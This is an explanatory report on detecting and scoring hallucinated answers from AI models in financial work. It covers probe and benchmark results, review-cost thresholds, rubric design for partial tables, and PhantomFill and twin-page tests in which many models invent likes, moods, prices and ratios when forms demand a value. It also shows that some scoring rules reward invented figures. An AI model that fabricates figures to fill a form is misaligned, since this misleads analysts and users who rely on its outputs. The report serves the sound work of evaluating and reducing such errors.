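### How well can detectors find the wrong answers?

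*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested how well a probe of a model's internal activity finds errors in financial calculations. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 6,100 FinQA questions, and Wang measured confidence by having the model answer each question eight more times.

When all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, 15% to 23% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On these unanimous answers, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best signal from the models' outputs, such as their own assessment of whether the answer was true.

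However, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters also reached about 0.63, by picking up surface features of the text. The trained models' internal activity therefore adds less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests. The probe on trained models was most useful for wrong calculations and wrong signs. It had no consistent advantage on errors of scale, the most common undetected error in Filing-Evidence. A probe trained on FinQA also did worse on TAT-QA than the model's own output signals typically did, so a firm would have to train a separate probe for each kind of task.

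Other detectors check an answer against the source document. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of detection, built from questions about long financial documents, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer. In its tests, off-the-shelf models had severe difficulty detecting the hallucinations, but further training on the benchmark's data was promising.

But a detector can do well on PHANTOM by measuring answer length, without reading the documents. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Detection* that PHANTOM's hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would catch all the hallucinations and classify at least 75% of all answers correctly.

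Chen and colleagues also generated new errors of nine kinds from PHANTOM's questions and tested a model-based detector on them. It missed 5.3% of invented regulatory claims, 6.8% of wrong numbers and 38.2% of reasoning errors. The highest miss rate, 46.8%, was for hallucinations in PHANTOM's original style. The detector caught small edits to the correct answer more reliably than larger departures from it. These rates are uncertain, since the paper gives the miss rate for date errors as 11.1% in one place and zero in another.

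Its overall accuracy was 80.2%, and a redesigned version reached 95.6%. Neither figure shows how many correct answers either version would withhold, because about 89% of the test answers were hallucinations, and a program that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%. The prompt for the redesigned version also included the correct answer, which a firm checking new answers wouldn't have.

In the *FinReflectKG* benchmark (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the mix of answers has the opposite effect and makes detectors look better than they are. The benchmark has 755 answers about annual reports, 68% of them grounded. The best detectors had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.86 for identifying grounded answers, but a program that called every answer grounded would score 0.81. A correlation measure distinguishes detectors from such a program better, because it gives 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth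 and 1 for perfect ones. On this measure, the best detector, a Qwen model acting as judge, scored 0.51.

That score fell to 0.21 when the judge also received facts, some of them wrong, that a program had extracted from the same reports. Kumar and colleagues found that the judges tended to rely more on these neatly formatted facts than on the text. Adding unverified evidence can therefore make a check worse.

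### Choosing a threshold when an analyst can check the answer

So far, a withheld answer has been counted as worth nothing. But if an analyst checks the withheld answer, the user may still get the right figure, and the loss is the cost of the analyst's time. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that the whole system's output should then be judged, and that a fixed penalty for declining is the special case in which the loss from the next decision-maker, such as the analyst, is constant.

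Let c be the cost of one review and E the price of an error, which *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) defines as the amount a user would pay to avoid a single wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, delivering it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. Sending it to an analyst who always finds the right figure costs c. Delivering it is cheaper when:

(1 − p)E < c

p > 1 − c/E

The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) puts the average cost of expert labour at $91.40 an hour, so a five-minute check costs about $7.62. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to the firm and a wrong one costs it $40. A wrong answer then leaves the firm $50 worse off than a right one, so the threshold is 1 − 7.62/50, or about 85%.

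Without an analyst, the penalty would be 4 and the threshold 80%. Having an analyst raises the threshold because sending a right answer for review costs $7.62, while withholding it loses $10. A firm with cheap review should therefore let the model answer fewer questions on its own. If a review cost more than $10, the firm would do better to leave doubtful questions unanswered.

This calculation needs reliable probabilities, which models often don't give. A firm can instead rank answers by how suspicious they look and decide how far down the list to review. Qwen3-8B got about 30 of every 100 FinQA questions wrong. Wang reports that reviewing the 10% of answers its probe rated most suspicious would catch 27% of the errors, while reviewing 20% would catch 45% and 30% would catch 58%. The next table combines those results with the $7.62 cost of a review and three possible costs per error. Each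 total per 100 answers is the cost of the reviews plus the cost of the remaining errors.

| Answers reviewed | Errors left | Total if an error costs $15 | $30 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1 | $452 | $903 | $3,010 |
| 10 | 22.0 | $406 | $735 | $2,273 |
| 20 | 16.6 | $401 | $649 | $1,808 |
| 30 | 12.6 | $418 | $608 | $1,493 |
| 100 | 0 | $762 | $762 | $762 |

The cheapest of these five options is to review 20 answers if an error costs $15, 30 if it costs $30, and all 100 if it costs $100. The first ten answers reviewed contain about eight errors, the next ten about five, and the next ten about four. About 18% of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, so reviewing all 70 saves money only if an error costs more than about $42.

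Analysts make mistakes too. If they get 10% of the reviewed answers wrong, checking those last 70 reduces the error rate only from 18% to 10%. At $100 an error, that saves about $8 per answer, barely more than the review costs.

The same method gives a rule for FinVerify. Its multi-step answers would take longer to check, so suppose each review takes half an hour and costs $45.70. Of the 357 answers, the judge would send 82 to an analyst and let 120 errors through, while FinVerify would send 267 and let 21 through. FinVerify's 185 extra reviews would catch 99 more errors, so it is cheaper than the judge when an error costs more than about $85. Above about $196, the cheapest option is to have the analyst check every answer. Below about $54, it is to deliver every answer without review.

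The cost of an error also varies within one firm. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on the chance that an answer is wrong, the error's impact, whether a reviewer can fix it and the cost of checking. In its test, this ranking nearly matched ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of answers, and did better on another. That result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix. A revenue figure with a 20% chance of being wrong, where an error would cost $500, has an expected loss of $100. A background figure with a 60% chance of being wrong, where an error would cost $20, has an expected loss of $12. If both take five minutes to check, the analyst should start with the revenue figure, even though it is much less likely to be wrong.

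## What should an answer look like when only some of the requested figures are available?

When a document supports only some of the requested figures, the most useful answer gives those figures, marks each of the others as missing, and keeps any estimate separate. Some scoring rules give such an answer the same score as a full table with invented entries, or a lower one.

Most of the tests described so far ask for one figure at a time. An analyst often wants a table, a completed form or a report, so the model has to decide for each figure whether to give it or decline.

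Suppose the analyst asks for ten financial ratios, but the file doesn't show current liabilities, the debts due within a year. Three of the ten (the current, quick and cash ratios) divide some measure of assets by current liabilities, so the model can't calculate them. It can calculate the other seven, such as net profit margin. The table gives scores for three possible outputs, assuming that whichever of these seven ratios the model gives are correct.

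| Scoring rule | Seven ratios, gaps marked | Ten ratios, three invented | Refusal of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (share of items supplied) | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of items right, gaps earn nothing | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Share of items right, justified gaps count | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Points with a penalty of 1 per wrong figure | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
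| Points with a penalty of 9 | 7 | −20 | 0 |
| One material invention fails the task | pass, if the rubric accepts gaps | fail | fail |

Scoring on completeness alone ranks an answer that invents the missing ratios above one that marks them as unavailable. A rubric that checks the figures but gives no credit for a marked gap scores the two answers equally, so inventing figures carries no penalty. The answer with the marked gap scores higher only if a justified gap earns credit or a wrong figure loses points.

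If each invented ratio loses L points, the table with inventions scores 7 − 3L, which is worse than a refusal once L is above about 2.3. This matches the confidence threshold used throughout, because a reader who can't tell which three ratios are invented has a 70% chance of picking a correct one.

The score also depends on what counts as one error. The model invented one number, current liabilities, and derived three ratios from it. If the penalty applied once per invented number instead of once per wrong ratio, the score would be 7 − L. Penalizing all three ratios seems fairer, because the analyst might use any of them. The ratios would also be consistent with one another, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the invention.

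### When one invention fails the whole task

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, the legal benchmark mentioned earlier, has the strictest rule and gives no credit to a document with even one material hallucination. AI agents produce documents for 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Artificial Analysis has three judges grade each document criterion by criterion and also checks it against the source material.

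The same rule would suit a financial report whose readers can't check each number, but it becomes more demanding as the report grows. Suppose each figure earns one point and a single invention loses all of them. A report with k figures is worth k points if they are all right. Adding another figure, with probability p of being right, raises the expected score only if:

p(k + 1) > k

p > k/(k + 1)

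If errors are independent, the chance that the existing figures are right doesn't affect whether to add another. An eighth ratio is worth adding only if it is more than 87.5% likely to be right, and a hundredth figure only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. In effect, the penalty for a wrong figure equals the number of figures already in the report.

Long reports will also fail often. If each of 50 figures has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%.

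A strict rule against hallucinations encourages models to mark missing figures only if the rubric allows gaps. If the analyst's table needed all ten ratios to pass, a table with seven ratios and three marked gaps would fail, while one with three invented ratios would pass whenever the judges missed the inventions. The judges must also decide which hallucinations are material, and they could decide either way on an invented figure in a footnote.

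### Forms that demand a value

Companies often have models fill in forms that software then reads, and some forms have no way to record a missing value. To test how models respond, Usman (2026), an independent researcher, gave 13 models the same inputs and questions in *PhantomFill* with three reply formats: ordinary prose, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in any field, and a form that required a value in every field.

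The inputs were social media posts and customer support tickets, not financial documents. For one post, the input showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. The models had to describe the sentiment and themes of the replies and give a representative reaction. The tickets were for untranscribed phone calls, and the forms had fields for the customer's mood, main complaints and a quotation.

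The table shows how often the models invented something about the posts. Each figure for a single model comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials with each form.

| Model | Prose | Form that allowed gaps | Form that required every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
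| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Allowing models to leave gaps clearly reduced invention in only two of them. GPT-5.5's invention rate fell from 100% to 0%, and Gemma 4 26B's fell from 100% to 60%. It made little or no difference for most of the others.

Haiku invented answers more often when the form allowed gaps. It refused the compulsory form in all 40 trials, but it accepted the optional one and invented answers in 58% of trials. Opus refused the compulsory form in 39 of 53 trials. When gaps were allowed, it usually returned a valid form with the gaps marked, which made its replies more usable even though its rate of invention hardly changed.

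Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but seven of the 13 models already invented something in at least 92% of their prose replies, so a form could hardly raise that rate. Some of the "inventions" are also guesses with some basis. Inferring a positive reaction from 12,400 likes is less serious than quoting a reply that the model never saw.

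A model can break the rules of a form given in a prompt, so Usman also ran five open models with software that allowed only valid forms. Even with "insufficient evidence" available, the models invented something in all 200 trials. They used the option 12 times, always for how controversial the post was and never for sentiment, themes or a reaction. Usman infers that the models detected the option but didn't use it where it meant giving up an answer. But all 12 uses came from two models, so the option may have had no effect on the other three.

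On the tickets, GPT-5.5 again invented nothing until the form required every value, and then invented something in all 20 trials. The field-by-field results are more informative:

| Field | Type | Invented, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's mood | choice from a fixed list | 20 |
| Main complaints | list with a minimum length | 3 |
| Representative quotation | free text | 0 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation was available. The fixed list had no equivalent option, so the model used the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts to report, for example, that the customer was "frustrated". It invented at least one answer on every form, but only 23 of the 60 answers (38%) were invented. A field that accepts only a number also leaves no room for an explanation, so forms for financial figures may lead to invented answers too, though Usman didn't test any.

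None of the three Claude models invented anything about the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused the compulsory form every time, and Opus returned its own short form with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when a transcript was available, so these refusals weren't due to general caution. But Sonnet's rate of invention was 90% on posts and zero on tickets, so neither result is a good guide to how it would complete a form about a company's accounts.

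A clear instruction may work better than an optional field. *Calling the AI bluff* (2026) reports a small test by Earn Honest Dollar, which runs a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another. Earn Honest Dollar wrote pairs of web pages that differed by one row, so that only one had the answer. Both pages included a tempting substitute, such as an old price labelled "Was $493.00". Sixteen models each extracted the data twice, once with an instruction to return null for anything the page didn't show and not to guess, and once without it.

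The models filled 405 of 573 missing fields (70.7%) without the instruction and 116 of 574 (20.2%) with it. All 16 models gave $493 as the current price without the instruction, but only one did with it. The improvement varied by model. Out of 36 missing fields each, Gemini 3.8 Flash went from inventing 14 values to 1, and Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19.

These results don't show whether correct extractions also fell, because Earn an Honest Dollar scored only the pages where the field was missing, not the matching pages that contained it. In Mohammadi's test, a similar instruction made one small model withhold 7% of the points its material supported. If the same happened here, the instruction would suppress about 40 correct values and prevent about 289 invented ones, which is worthwhile if an invented value does at least about a seventh as much harm as a correct value does good. The operator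 wrote the pages and ran each model on them only once.

### How financial benchmarks treat gaps and inventions

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests AI agents on the work of a financial analyst. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47% accuracy, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56%. The leaderboard lists accuracy, cost, tokens and time, but it doesn't separate missing figures from wrong ones, so Fable's other 30.5% could be mostly either. With one point earned per correct answer and one lost per wrong answer, Neon would overtake Fable if its share of wrong answers were one percentage point lower than Fable's.

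*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 7,500 questions about SEC filings, a third each on single passages, comparisons of companies, and changes at one company over time. Three AI judges label each answer correct, partial (accurate but missing something important), incorrect or a failure. Accuracy is the share labelled correct.

These labels show a difference between people and models that accuracy would not show. The table gives results for the 2,500 company comparisons, with the relevant passages supplied.

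| Respondent | Correct | Partial | Incorrect | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2,067 | 370 | 63 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 1,091 | 683 | 716 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 722 | 949 | 812 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 536 | 370 | 1,517 |

Of the experts' answers that weren't correct, 85% were partial, meaning they left something out. For GPT-5, the share was only 48%.

The "failure" label covers empty, irrelevant and off-topic replies as well as abstentions, so DeepSeek-V3's 1,517 failures don't show how often it declined because it lacked an answer. Jiang and colleagues average the judges' labels only when the judges disagree, using a scale that gives a failure 0 and an incorrect answer 1. This scale ranks a failure below a wrong answer, whereas a penalty for errors would rank it above.

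*Fin-RATE* is also poorly suited to testing how models handle missing figures. For questions comparing companies, the instructions for writing reference answers banned phrases such as "not disclosed" and excluded topics on which either company lacked information. A correct answer to these questions should therefore never need to mark a figure as missing. The judges don't see the filings and are instructed to penalise only contradictions of the reference answer. If the reference covered only the analyst's seven supported ratios, a judge would have no basis for rejecting three invented ones.

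Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* (AWE) uses artificial investment documents with an exact answer key. It labels each field correct, missing or wrong, and separates errors of scale, rounding and sign. If a model fills in a field that the document doesn't state, or adds a list entry that doesn't exist, AWE counts the error separately and doesn't reduce the accuracy score. The next table applies these rules to the earlier example, assuming the answer key covers only the seven supported items.

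| Benchmark | Seven items, gaps marked | Ten items, three invented | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-RATE | correct | probably correct | failure |
| AWE | 100% accuracy | 100% accuracy, with three inventions counted separately | 0% accuracy |

The first two outputs would tie if ranked by AWE accuracy, but the separate counts let a reader decide how heavily to penalize invented figures, which a single accuracy score doesn't allow.

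### What does Saturn's 57% include?

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (September 2026) reported that 57% of AI answers to financial questions were wrong. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), which tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt. Saturn asked each question five times and excluded one retired model from the 57% figure.

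The 57% failure rate includes incomplete answers, because an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Randall gives four kinds of failure as shares of all failures. The last column multiplies these shares by 57%, assuming that each failure has one label.

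| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Relied on out-of-date rules | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

About 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete, and about 25% failed for other reasons. It would be accurate to describe the combined 57% as "wrong or incomplete", but not simply as "wrong". Invented rules, the closest category to hallucination, accounted for only about 3% of answers.

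A reply that declined to answer would presumably fail because it would lack the required figures, but neither Randall nor Saturn's summary mentions refusals. The 57% therefore can't be used to measure how often the models declined.

The strict standard also helps explain why the pass rate was only 12% on hard questions, compared with 54% on the easiest ones. Hard questions had several parts and probably more requirements. If a model meets each requirement 77% of the time, independently, it will pass 59% of questions with two requirements but only 12% of those with eight. Some of the drop could therefore come from having more requirements rather than from weaker knowledge.

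There is a good case for counting incomplete advice as a failure. An analyst who asked for ten ratios can see that three are missing, but someone asking about a pension may not know that a deadline exists, so an unmarked omission can mislead them as badly as an error. A reply that states the rule and tells the user to look up the deadline is much safer, although it would apparently also fail under Saturn's standard. Saturn sells AI tools to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumer chatbots are unreliable.

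### Labelled estimates and substitutes

When a requested figure is missing, a model can give an estimate or a related figure and label it, as GPT-5.4 did with revenue in JurisTech's airline test. If this quarter's current ratio isn't available, last year's may still help the analyst. The label matters because it can determine whether the answer is true. In the twin-page test, $493 was false in the field for the current price, but would have been accurate and possibly useful if labeled as the previous price.

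The main argument against estimates is that their labels get lost when an analyst copies only the number or software ignores the comment beside it. Errors in estimates also carry into later calculations. If a model estimates current liabilities at 20% below their true value, all three ratios that use them will be 25% too high, so a true current ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.5. Each of those ratios would need its own label.

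Partial credit can also encourage worthless estimates. If a gap earns nothing and any labelled estimate earns half a point, a model can raise its score by estimating every missing figure. *DeepWeb-Bench* avoids this in its Qualcomm question by giving a range with a method only half as much credit as a marked gap. Under that scoring, the analyst's table would score 10 with marked gaps, 8.5 with labelled ranges and 7 with invented figures. A benchmark that gives credit for ranges must also limit their width, because a current ratio "between 0 and 100" would almost always be right.

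A form can reduce the risk of lost labels by giving estimates and substitutes their own rows and recording the status of every value. With made-up figures, part of the analyst's table might look like this:

| Item | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit margin, this quarter | 8.4% | calculated | net income ÷ revenue, both in the file |
| Current ratio, this quarter | empty | not available | the file doesn't give current liabilities |
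| Current ratio, last year-end | 1.6 | substitute | last year's balance sheet |

Software could then use only the rows marked "calculated" and leave the substitute for the analyst to judge. This layout works only if the model uses the empty value, which most models in *PhantomFill* failed to do. The instructions should therefore also tell the model not to guess. Usman didn't test whether people keep such labels when they reuse a figure.

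Whether to ask for estimates depends on how they will be used. An analyst narrowing 200 companies down to 20 can work with a rough range, because a later check will catch most mistakes. For a ratio that decides whether a borrower has broken the terms of a loan, an empty cell is better than an estimate, because someone then has to find the missing page.
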